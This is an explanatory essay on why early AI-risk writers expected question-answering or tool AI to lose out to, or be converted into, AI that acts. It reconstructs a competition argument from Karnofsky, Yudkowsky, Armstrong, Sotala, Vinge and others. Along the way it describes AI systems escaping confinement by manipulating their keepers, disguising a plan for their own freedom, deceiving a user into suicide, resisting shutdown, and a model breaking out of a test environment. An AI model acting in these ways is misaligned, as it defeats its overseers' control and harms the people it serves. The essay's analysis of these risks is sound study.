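# Why early AI-risk writers expected advisory AI to lose out to AI that acts

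## What boxed, oracle and tool AI meant

During the 2000s, a small group of writers on the dangers of advanced AI began to discuss limiting AI systems to answering questions or giving advice, and leaving every action to people. Discussion of this precaution continued through a public dispute in 2012 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One objection was that an AI that only advises is worth less to its owner than one that acts, so competition would push owners to lift the limit, or ruin those who kept it. This objection was largely separate from the question of whether the precaution would work.

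Suppose two haulage firms each own an equally capable AI. Given the same orders, roads and weather, both AIs find the same best plan for the next day's deliveries. The first firm's AI displays the plan, and a manager reads it, perhaps changes it, and tells the drivers what to do. The second firm's AI books the lorries itself, and books a replacement when one breaks down at three in the morning. How much more does the second firm earn, and is the difference large enough to decide what happens to the first?

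The value of autonomy is the extra return an owner gets from letting a system act instead of advise, when the system's ability is the same in both cases. If the second firm's AI also planned better routes, we couldn't tell how much of its higher profits came from letting it act. If the value of autonomy is large, the first firm may keep its system as an adviser and lose its customers to the second, which is called displacement. Or its owner may remove the limits and turn the adviser into an agent, which is called conversion. An owner with a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to stop or ignore all rivals, does not face this competition.

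### Ways of confining an AI

An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A confined AI's output reaches the world only through humans. Builders could try to confine a system with barriers (boxed AI), by giving it suitable goals (oracle AI), or by designing it so that there is nothing to restrain (tool AI). Early writers did not always keep these terms distinct.

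A boxed AI is confined by external barriers. For instance, it may have no network access and be able to send text only to one screen. Boxing does not rely on any assumption about what the system is trying to do. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, proposed adding an ammeter wired to a circuit breaker, so that the machine could never draw more energy than its builders had allowed for the question.

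An oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow one. The definition doesn't specify what keeps the system from doing more. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the relevant chapter for the same reading group, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be a rational agent that can act only by answering, or might not resemble an agent at all. Its builders could restrict it to answering by shaping its motives or by limiting its powers. Many writers assumed that an oracle would be boxed. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in a wiki on AI safety, notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as the same subject.

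Tool AI is Holden Karnofsky's term for software that computes and displays options for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps does.

Bostrom set the oracle at one end of a scale. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The name suggests a ruler, but Grace points out that an AI which held down an office job and never took over anything would also be a sovereign. The scale measures how much the owner delegates:

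| Kind of system | What the owner delegates | What people still do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Finding the answer | Decide whether to use it, and carry out every action | Pocket calculator, search engine |
| Genie | Carrying out one command | Choose each new command | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Choosing and carrying out actions towards a standing objective | Set the objective | Automated trading system, self-driving car |

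A member of the reading group tentatively suggested these examples. He also counted GPS driving assistants as genies, although Karnofsky used a route planner as his model of a tool. Bostrom saw only a small difference between genies and sovereigns. A genie told to "run the company" would have about as much freedom as most sovereigns need.

Confinement is appealing because nothing outside the machine is meant to change until a person has read its output and decided to act on it. Bostrom makes this point when he compares oracles and genies. In Grace's summary, a builder who expects to need heavy physical containment might do better to withhold access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. An engineer can study a blueprint, show it to colleagues and throw it away, which is often easier than undoing an action.

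### Karnofsky's tool and the oracle

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the subject while assessing the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. His Google Maps analogy goes back to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who defended the institute's work. Karnofsky asked Tallinn to picture an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across domains, that worked like Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program returns a set of instructions, with aids for seeing what would happen along the way and at the end. If the user adds a constraint or corrects the goal, the program calculates again. It does not carry out the instructions, just as Google Maps does not drive the car unless someone connects the two. Karnofsky thought connecting them would be neither easy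 nor tempting to any reasonable person.

He made the case publicly the following year in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which set out several objections to the institute on LessWrong, an online forum where many of its supporters wrote. The passage on tools also circulated as a separate post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, he wrote that Google Maps considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. He argued that one could describe its behaviour as maximising something, but that no single quantity drives the whole program and nothing would lead it to trick the user into taking a particular road.

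Karnofsky then reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to the last step, which is also where the two haulage firms differ. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its likely intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well. IBM's Watson could work either way. It spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its best candidates with a score beside each.

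The data set D is fixed in this definition. If the best way to raise P is to gather more data, the tool reports this and describes how it would gather it. Karnofsky allowed exceptions, such as a short list of safe, pre-approved actions for fetching information.

Karnofsky distinguished this tool from an oracle, which he had seen people in the institute's circle describe in two ways. In one, the oracle is an AI with a dangerous goal, and its owners hope to coerce it into answering questions. In the other, its builders have carefully given it a goal that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully, and he suspected that such a goal would be as hard to construct as a fully benevolent one. Karnofsky's tool displays results because its instructions include a step for doing so. It has no desire to answer, and nobody holds it captive because it isn't trying to escape. It may misread a question and rank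 the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

One sympathetic reader, commenting on the reposted objection, compared tool AI to a function that takes a list of options with their values and returns the number of the option with the highest value. The function does nothing with that number. The user supplies new inputs each time and decides what to do with the output.

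Critics thought Karnofsky's tool AI was just an oracle under a new name, and one of his own earlier remarks gave that reading some support. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps system as a form of oracle. Tallinn replied that the system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or an "oracle in disguise", which seemed safe because the two men were imagining it at work in a narrow domain. Based on Karnofsky's answers, Tallinn leaned towards the first option, but Karnofsky did not fully accept that one either.

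Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, wrote of a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" instead of a "tool AI", meaning an oracle that produces plans and does not rewrite its own code. He argued that a planning oracle and an agent would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a predictive model of the world, for example, and some way of locating the user within it. The oracle's last step, "Describe the consequences to the user", sounds innocent in English. Written as mathematics, it turns into something like "bring the user's beliefs about the consequences closer to reality", which already looks like a goal of changing what a person believes.

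Yudkowsky had made a related point in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which both Karnofsky and Grace quote. He wrote that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and then choose a good answer from an enormous number of possible ones. In his example, telling someone the time seems to involve no goal only because we overlook the steps that made it possible, such as buying the watch. Karnofsky found the passage vague. It did not address his comparison to ordinary software, which searches and ranks without anyone supposing that it wants anything.

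Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If an oracle is any AI that only answers questions, then Karnofsky's tool is an oracle, and his 2011 remark was correct. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16* took this view, describing tool AI as a particular way of using an oracle, to strengthen the intelligence of its human operators. Another participant quoted Bostrom's own definition of a tool as an AI that its makers did not design to pursue goals. Definitions cannot settle whether a program could search for plans well enough to count as a general intelligence and still have no goals of its own.

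Whether an advisory AI has motives matters less to the argument about competition than one might expect from how heated the debate was. A haulage firm that uses AI only for advice has to wait for its manager to act on that advice in either case.

### In the loop and on the loop

That manager is a human in the loop, someone who must approve each action before it happens. The second firm may also employ someone to watch the system book lorries and press a stop button if necessary. This person is a human on the loop, who can step in but whose approval the system doesn't need. If both people fell asleep, only the second firm's lorries would still leave.

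People often use "human oversight" both for a system that waits for consent before acting, which puts a person in the loop, and for an agent that goes ahead unless somebody objects, which puts the person on the loop. Either arrangement can include a preview, a description of what the system is about to do, which Bostrom, in Grace's summary, suggested a genie or a sovereign might offer. Owners can also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. In his second objection, Karnofsky describes something similar for data collection, where developers would let the AI skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

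### The Friendly AI position

Most of the writers who pressed the competition argument hardest were also defending Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's project of making advanced AI safe through its goals rather than through outside restraints. Yudkowsky had challenged the economist Caplan to say which of his premises he denied, and Caplan (2016) quotes the first two. The first is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice, which Caplan accepted. The second is that an AI could harm people without hating them, because it may have another use for the atoms they are made of. Yudkowsky concluded that the builders of a powerful AI must get its goals right, and he told Karnofsky that a planning oracle would require nearly the same specialists as an agent. The competition argument gave Friendly AI further support, because if somebody will eventually build a powerful agent,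 however many careful owners keep their AIs as advisers, a great deal depends on that agent's goals. A commenter on the reposted objection took the institute's position to be that agents are coming regardless, so someone should at least try to build a Friendly one first. Karnofsky and Tallinn had touched on the same point in 2011. Tallinn granted that research on Friendliness would probably be of little help once a powerful oracle existed and someone could use it to take over the world, but he thought the research was useful because it raised the chance that a Friendly AI would come first.

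## The argument premise by premise

No early author set out the competition argument in full. Several writers stated parts of it, often in a sentence or two on the way to another point. Put together, the parts make an argument with four premises:

1. An AI that acts earns more for its owner than an AI of equal ability that only advises.
2. An owner can turn an adviser into an agent cheaply.
3. Owners compete, and the extra return from acting is large enough to decide who wins.
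4. No agreement, law or decisive lead stops the owners who switch to agents.

If all four are true, confined systems either do not stay confined or do not matter, and safety cannot rest on confinement.

This argument is a reconstruction. The researcher Kaj Sotala came nearest to stating it in full, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He wrote that a company is likely to lose to competitors whose AIs run their businesses if it doesn't do the same, so it will want AIs that can act more autonomously than theirs. That covers the premises about extra return and competition. He did not discuss what it would cost to convert an advisory AI into one that acts, or whether a law might prevent it.

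### What fails without each premise

If acting brings no extra return, the two haulage firms earn the same and the cautious one can carry on. Somebody might still free an AI for other reasons. Sotala lists several: a designer may come to see the AI as something like a child with a right to act for itself, a team may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its AI is safe, and a dying person may feel they have little to lose. Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, later adds criminals and terrorists. Any of these people could cause confinement to fail, but they put no pressure on an owner who would prefer to be careful.

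In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at getting things done, and that they will also learn and reason better because they can act. Premise 1 assumes equal ability, so it contains only the first claim. If Gwern is also right about learning and reasoning, the adviser's owner is at a greater disadvantage than the four premises imply, because the adviser will also be less able than an agent.

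Suppose instead that converting an adviser into an agent is expensive. The adviser's owner then can't respond to a rival's agent by converting its own system. This protects confinement only if rivals face a similar expense. A rival that builds an agent from the start has nothing to convert, so the cautious owner may still lose to it.

Premise 3 depends on how large the extra return is. Suppose hauliers charge £100 for a delivery that costs them £96. If letting the AI act saves a firm £1 per delivery, the firm can cut its price to £99 and still make £4. A competitor that uses its AI only for advice has to match that price, so it makes £3 and stays in business. If letting the AI act saves £6, the firm can charge £95 and make £5, while the competitor loses £1 on every delivery. Letting the AI act pays better in both cases, but only the £6 saving forces the competitor to switch or close.

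An owner with no rivals might also let its AI act on its own for the extra money, but it could decide that the money wasn't worth the risk. Competition is supposed to take that choice away, which is why Gwern describes reliance on tool AIs as a "highly unstable equilibrium". Even if every owner starts with an AI that only advises, any one of them could do better by switching to one that acts.

Rules can cancel the advantage even when it is large. If the law required a person to approve every lorry booking, and inspectors enforced it, no haulier would need to worry about a competitor saving £6 by leaving the person out. An owner with a decisive lead could, if it wanted to, do the same by keeping its own AI confined and stopping everyone else from releasing theirs. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to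 adopt them will always be there. A rule that held for ten years and then collapsed would fit his prediction, though ten years might be enough for a careful project that only needed time.

The step from "agents win" to "safety cannot rest on confinement" also assumes that the winning agents are dangerous, which is not one of the four premises. Booking agents could replace every adviser in the haulage industry without anything terrible happening. Defenders of Friendly AI argued separately for the danger. If they were right that a single powerful agent could cause a catastrophe, somebody would only have to build one, whether or not agents won the market. Premise 3 could then be much weaker than the reconstruction makes it.

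### Displacement and conversion

A confined AI can be displaced without changing. Sotala describes how cautious researchers might build an AI and contain it successfully, yet gain little if another group later built one and deliberately set it free. The contained AI could be perfectly safe and still give excellent advice, but to an organisation that no longer had much influence.

The careful organisation itself converts its advisory AI into one that acts. After losing two contracts, the manager of the first haulage firm gives the AI a password to the booking system. This step depends on premise 2, because a firm that is already losing money may not be able to afford a long rebuilding project.

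A precaution that works against conversion may do nothing about displacement. If builders made an adviser hard to convert, for example by making its output unusable by machines, displacement would become more likely because the owner would have no quick way to keep up with rivals. An agreement among all the hauliers to keep their AIs as advisers would prevent displacement for as long as they kept to it, but any of them could break it within an afternoon if conversion is that quick.

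Sotala also considers a case that is harder to classify, in which an AI remains contained but ends up making the decisions because people lack the time or confidence to check its advice, or because following it protects them from blame. He mentions robots that locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, giving it a gun would only remove a formality. The equivalent in haulage is a manager who approves every plan without reading it. This isn't strictly conversion, because the owner hasn't removed any limit, but the AI has much the same influence as an agent would. The owner doesn't get the full value of autonomy either, because the manager still has to be awake to approve plans at three in the morning.

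### Escape and dangerous answers

A common objection to boxing was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would escape, either by manipulating the people around it or by finding a weakness in the physical security. Sotala thought that careful design might still succeed if it combined an AI that was motivated to stay contained with outside safeguards to monitor it. Escape would be a worry even if there were only one advanced AI in the world. A perfect box would prevent it but would leave the worry about competition, because the AI's owner could still let it out. Sotala says that ways of confining AI would not be sufficient "even if we knew that those ways worked".

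An AI that stays in its box can also do harm through its answers. Stuart Armstrong, who had written with Bostrom and Anders Sandberg about confining AI, took up Karnofsky's distinction in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would display both and the user would presumably choose the second. But the user sees only a summary, and Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that a summary might leave out a plan's most important drawback or describe the plan as attractively as possible.

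Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* contains a grimmer example, adapted from a reader's comment. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is no cure and that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. In another example, the oracle supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can verify by their own reasoning that the protein will fold as the oracle predicts. A laboratory could at least test the protein before a doctor gave it to anyone. How serious this problem is depends partly on how many answers people can test before relying on them.

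An oracle can give a dangerous answer to a trusting user even without competition between firms. Competition may make this more likely, since a firm in a hurry checks less. But even if every answer were honest, clear and harmless, a haulier that used the oracle could still lose its customers to a firm whose AI booked the lorries itself.

### Armstrong's "Tools want to become agents"

Armstrong made a further argument in *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey. He considered a tool AI that has to find the best plan for achieving some goal, using only resources its controller has, such as energy, money and social power. The best plan uses these resources most effectively, and the AI is itself one of them and may be the most useful. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better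 as the AI gets smarter.

The plan need not mention any of this. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the tool's software into an agent's design. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. One commenter objected that a program able to plan its own conversion must already be an agent by definition. Armstrong replied that the program could just be ranking plans by quality, as a tool does, and that the plan to use it as an agent would rank first.

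The most persistent objection was that people usually ask for something limited. The commenter argued that a tool AI told to make a million paperclips and stop won't turn itself into an agent with a permanent goal of making paperclips, because that agent would not stop. Likewise, someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what is in the plan. The tool could stop as instructed, and the person who followed its suggestion would then build the agent. He thought anyone who could write a properly limited goal would already have solved the problem of building an AI with little impact on the rest of the world, and most of the problem of Friendliness.

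The objection is convincing for Google Maps, which chooses only among routes and so can't choose to become an agent. Another participant pointed out that Google had narrowed the search in advance, probably by hand, and said that narrowing it safely was the hard part. The reply was that an AI with a human grasp of language would understand the limits implied in a request. That may be so, but a planner that understands what someone meant will not necessarily rank its options accordingly. Armstrong claimed only that the argument held in a toy situation, and said that working out how far it extended to real systems was a much longer project.

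Readers also disagreed about whether such a tool would conceal its plan. One thought that an oracle asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer would have no reason to be devious, and might well answer, openly and correctly, that its owners should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer. Another replied that people would block an open request for freedom and resources, so a tool looking for the plan most likely to succeed would give a higher score to the same request described as "How to give everyone a hug and a pony".

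Armstrong's argument shares premise 1 with the competition argument, since both assume that an AI is worth more as an agent, but it doesn't require rivals. The proposal to convert the AI appears in the AI's own output, and an owner who recognises it can refuse. A haulier losing contracts would think of conversion unprompted and would find it expensive to refuse. The similar titles have probably encouraged people to merge the two arguments. In the economic part of Gwern's essay, however, the owners and customers, rather than the AI, want the change. He writes that autonomous agents "are what we and the free market want".

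A more recent claim is that training produces agents whether or not anyone wants them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also states that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense. If the claim about training is right, developers may be unable to build a reliable tool in Karnofsky's sense. They could still keep their systems off the internet, but the business reason explains why they might not.

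### The route planner and the self-driving car

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was a route planner, and the self-driving car was an obvious reply. Gwern wrote that people want to arrive without having driven, rather than get good advice from Google Maps about how to drive there. The self-driving car supports some premises of the competition argument better than others, so it helps the argument less than it first seems to.

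Comparing a self-driving car with a route planner is unfair because premise 1 requires equal ability, and the car can do things the planner can't, such as recognise a cyclist. A fair comparison would put the same driving software in two cars, where it operates the brakes in one and tells a person when to brake in the other. The advice would be nearly worthless, since the car might hit the cyclist before the person could react. Autonomy therefore has enormous value for braking but almost none for choosing the route on the same journey, because a driver can accept a suggested route in a second.

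Turning a route planner from Karnofsky's tool into his agent was difficult, because the last step between them includes seeing the road and controlling the car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By then, Google Maps had been giving directions for about fifteen years, and people still needed licences. Most of the delay came from developing abilities that the route planner lacked. A driving system that already works well with a person at the wheel is closer to what premise 2 describes, although its owner must still show that it is safe without a driver.

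The competition in premise 3 is between the firms that use the technology. A taxi company that pays drivers to follow a route planner competes with one that has no drivers to pay, and the saving in wages could decide which survives. Route planning itself would still be needed, because self-driving cars need directions too. Private motorists don't face this competition, so someone who likes driving can keep doing it after a neighbour buys a self-driving car.

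Governments can also keep driverless cars off the road, at least for a time. Cars are large, use public roads and carry number plates, so a company could hardly run a fleet in secret. It could much more easily hide that a manager had stopped reading the delivery plans before approving them.

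## How the argument was stated before 2012

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) doubted that any government could hold back automation. He used competition as an argument against bans and, briefly, against one way of confining an AI. Over the next eighteen years, other people added to the competition argument, often in a comment or an email about something else. Yudkowsky's main essay on oracles from those years left competition out.

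### Vinge on bans, barriers and rules

Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working once it happened. He wrote that the work would go on even if every government feared it. Each advance in automation, he argued, brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

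Vinge's argument covers premise 3, that competition decides who wins, and premise 4, that no law or agreement prevents it. But he was explaining why somebody would build advanced AI at all, not comparing an AI that acts with an equally able one that advises.

Vinge then turned to confinement, an idea he credited to Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could surround a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge argued that a machine held by physical barriers could escape. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside. Within a few such years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened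 to set him free.

The same ratio could have supported an argument from competition. If a master takes one minute to approve a suggestion, the prisoner experiences a wait of nearly two years, and a rival who did not require approval could use that time. Vinge thought the prisoner would escape from slow masters, but he did not ask whether those masters would also fall behind other people.

He does mention competition in his argument against rules. He wrote that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. He made the point in a parenthesis, which he kept in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay.

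This comes close to premise 1, except that Vinge's rule-bound machine loses because it is less capable. His point would apply to the first haulage firm if rules made its AI find worse routes, but not if the AI found the same routes as its rival and then waited for the manager. Still, the parenthesis shows that someone had used competition as an argument against a form of confinement by 1993, before the comments and emails of 2007 to 2011.

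Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge was hopeful about keeping people involved. He thought improving the partnership between people and computers was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an AI by itself. His proposals included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also worried that decision support systems were too "oracular", and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. If teams of people and computers did better than machines alone at some tasks, it would be worth keeping a person involved, and premise 1 would fail for those tasks.

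He also remarked that competition need not be deadly, because today's losers copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He meant this as mild reassurance, but it is a problem for anyone relying on confinement, because a haulier that copies the winner's method turns its advisory AI into an agent.

### Drift without rivals

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, drew wide attention to a passage that resembles the competition argument. The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted, with some discomfort, that he saw merit in the reasoning.

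Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. People would then let machines make more and more decisions, simply because the machines' decisions "will bring better results than man-made ones". He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

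The gain Kaczynski describes comes from better decisions, which an adviser could supply for a person to carry out, so the passage does not contain premise 1, even though the owner does better by relying on the machine. The passage also mentions no rivals, and a world government with no competitors could drift into dependence in the same way. The closest match is Sotala's later case of a contained AI whose users no longer have the time or confidence to check its advice. When Joy described his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is roughly how Kaczynski thought the drift would happen.

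Joy's essay also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on competition. Moravec recalled that North American mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of the continents joining. He wrote that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push their prices beyond what people could pay. He saw "some breathing room" because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes and could use them to support people on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long time.

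Moravec therefore had a version of premise 3 and a reason to think premise 4 might fail for a while. But his robots already act for themselves, and the losers are humans who can't afford to live. He was not writing about owners who must choose between an adviser and an agent.

### Oracles in the Friendly AI literature

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features that would make an AI benevolent. According to a short summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the book covers AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky asked how to make such a system safe, not whether an owner who built an adviser instead would lose out.

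Omohundro (2008) opened his paper by warning that a robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to copy itself into other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He traced these dangers to the nature of systems that pursue goals. He used economic theory to predict how an advanced AI would behave, whereas the competition argument depends on a prediction about how the AI's owners would behave.

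In December 2005, people on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, discussed oracles in the thread *Re: Passive AI*. One participant expected people to misuse an oracle if the public knew about it, at least until "some fool" asked it how to build a self-improving AI that would serve the fool's own goals. The participant thought cautious and moral researchers who built an oracle in secret would probably reduce the risk of a Friendly AI project. A respondent conceded that it might be hard to put the right people in charge of the questions, but added that it might be just as hard to make sure the right people built the first artificial general intelligence, whether they worked for Yudkowsky's institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations.

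Both participants were thinking about one group with one early system. The fool's question would lead to something like conversion, but out of personal ambition and not because a rival was winning. Researchers who keep their oracle secret have no customers to lose, so they can take as long as they like over its answers, provided nobody else is close to building an agent. The proposal depends on that condition, but the participants discussed who should control the first system and not how long it would remain the only one.

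In August 2008, Yudkowsky devoted an essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, to oracles. He claimed that an AI needs goals in order to think, and he made the usual argument about escape and another about side effects. He wrote that it would not help to give the AI a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. An AI that took the goal literally could never satisfy it, and specifying which effects count would bring back much of the difficulty of building a Friendly AI.

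None of this involves competition. Yudkowsky came closest to discussing the value of autonomy when he asked why an oracle that already knew which questions people ought to ask would need human questioners. He also disliked people directing powers that no human could have invented, and compared this to politicians being able to launch nuclear weapons they could not have designed. On this view, the human in the loop is an extra source of danger. Even an owner with no rivals would have this reason to remove that person, provided the AI's goals were right. If the goals were wrong, the person might be the last protection left, so the argument helps only someone who has already solved the problem of Friendliness.

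### The comments by Tyler and Sotala

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Tim Tyler added an argument that the essay had left out. He wrote that an AI which only produces advice keeps humans in the loop and is therefore "a very slow way to interact with the world". He thought anyone who insisted on building one would probably be overrun by a huge army of robots belonging to somebody with a different strategy. Meanwhile, their own AI would be screaming to be let out of its box, since that would be the only reasonable way to prevent this.

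Tyler's three sentences contain premise 1, that acting is faster than advising, and a military form of premise 3, that the slower side loses. He described displacement by the robots, followed by a plea for conversion. He did not say what conversion would cost, or why no agreement would stop the robots' owner. A comment in the same thread partly states premise 4. It describes a deliberately limited AI as a handicapped AI and advises anyone who plans to build one to make sure that it prevents all other AIs from taking off. This implies that a confined system is reasonable only for an owner with a decisive lead.

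Kaj Sotala had been making a similar point, which he thought was easier for people to grasp than Yudkowsky's critique. His *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007) included the question of whether people could avoid worrying about Friendly AI by building AIs as pure advisers. He reposted the question under Yudkowsky's essay with an answer. He wrote that all human activity is slow and that things are "much more efficient" if the system can carry out decisions and form objectives without people. He asked readers to consider two competing corporations or nations. After seeing Tyler's comment, he acknowledged that Tyler had made the point first and more concisely.

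The two corporations closely resemble the two haulage firms, and they combine premises 1 and 3 in a commercial setting. Sotala, however, asked for an AI that also forms objectives, whereas the second haulage firm's AI books lorries in pursuit of an objective that the firm has set. An AI that forms objectives could decide that the firm should stop delivering furniture and start delivering medicine. It is much less obvious that an owner gains from delegating this decision, since a firm may need thousands of bookings a day but seldom needs a new purpose.

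Another commenter asked what good efficiency is to a corporation's president who has pressed a button that makes an AI run the company. This objection has some force against premise 1, since an owner who enjoys being in charge loses something that isn't reflected in profits. It is weaker against premise 3, because a president who keeps control may still lose the company if a rival willing to let an AI run it undercuts them.

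Other readers argued about whether an oracle would scream. One thought it would not care about the robots and would just answer relevant questions. The reply was that, when asked such a question, it might tell its owners they would lose unless they quickly built an agent, and attach 300,000 lines of code for building one. This version of the argument does not require the oracle to want anything. It also makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, because the oracle would do most of the conversion work.

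A commenter called Shane described a less obvious way for an advisory AI to become one that acts. He imagined a machine that takes in data, maintains a huge table of probabilities and has no goals. Its users might notice that a small change, letting it collect its own data, would greatly improve its predictions, "and before you know it the machine is no longer such a passive machine". Because the users want accuracy, they would be tempted to make this change even without rivals, and the resulting system would be more capable as well as more autonomous.

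One reader, who had just written four paragraphs in favour of a safe AI, concluded from Tyler's comment that "a safe AI would be dangerous because it's safe", and that whoever could build an AI should hand the world to it before somebody meaner or dumber did the same. The reader found this frightening because it meant rushing when it was most important to think twice. The conclusion goes further than Tyler's premises, which imply that an adviser is a poor defence against somebody else's agent, but not that an agent built in a hurry would be any better for its builder.

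In an undated reply to Tyler, a reader disputed premise 4. The reader argued that if AI researchers will not cooperate, Friendly AI is doomed as well, and if they will, they can agree to restrict AI to oracles as easily as they can agree on anything else. Another reader answered that only a few researchers might be able to build a powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects a lasting market of competing AIs, since a single Friendly AI would face the same careless rivals as an oracle. Friendly AI's supporters could avoid it by assuming that the first Friendly AI would deal with its rivals. One comment in the thread lists stopping other people from switching on dangerous AIs among the things a truly friendly AI could do. But this assumption gives the first system a decisive lead, and anyone who makes it has to explain why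 the owner of the first oracle would not have one too. Karnofsky made almost exactly this point three years later.

### Tallinn's question and Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued the exchange by email until 24 June. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute's research would ever be useful. He used the example of a "Google Maps AGI" (GMAGI) to argue that a very powerful AI could take a form that made work on Friendliness irrelevant.

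On 25 May, Tallinn sent four questions. He asked whether a GMAGI had to contain a full oracle, whether a simple "master function" could turn it into an agent, and whether its developer would be quick to ask it for improvements to its own code. The last question was about competition. In a world with several competing GMAGIs, he asked, wouldn't the groups running them be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful? He listed three ways to do it:

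- improve the system's ability to predict
- reduce the time it spends unused, for example while "waiting for next human interaction"
- sabotage the competing systems

Only the item about waiting concerns the value of autonomy. Better prediction would help an adviser as much as an agent, and a group could sabotage its rivals by following an adviser's plan. Tallinn also measured waiting by the machine's idle time, which an owner can reduce while still approving every action. For example, the first haulage firm's AI could plan Thursday's deliveries while the manager reads the plan for Wednesday. But giving the AI more to do would not get a broken-down lorry replaced at three in the morning. Tyler was concerned with that delay, which is harder to remove while a person has to approve each action.

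Karnofsky replied the next day, "Yes, especially 3)", referring to sabotage, but the point did not seem very relevant to him. He thought that switching on a GMAGI a day before anyone else would be a decisive advantage. Its owner could use it to develop superweapons quickly and gain control of the world, including everyone else trying to build an AGI. Several GMAGIs might exist at once, but he thought it very unlikely that reckless and unethical people would be running all of them. The first such person to switch one on would probably win, "with or without self-modification".

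In his reply, Karnofsky accepted premise 1, at least for the sake of argument. He agreed that groups would feel pressure to spend less time waiting for people, which they would feel only if waiting put them at a disadvantage. He denied premise 4, which says that nobody gains a lead decisive enough to stop the owners who switch to agents. If the first owner can stop everyone else, autonomy may be very valuable and still make no difference, because no competitor remains to benefit from it.

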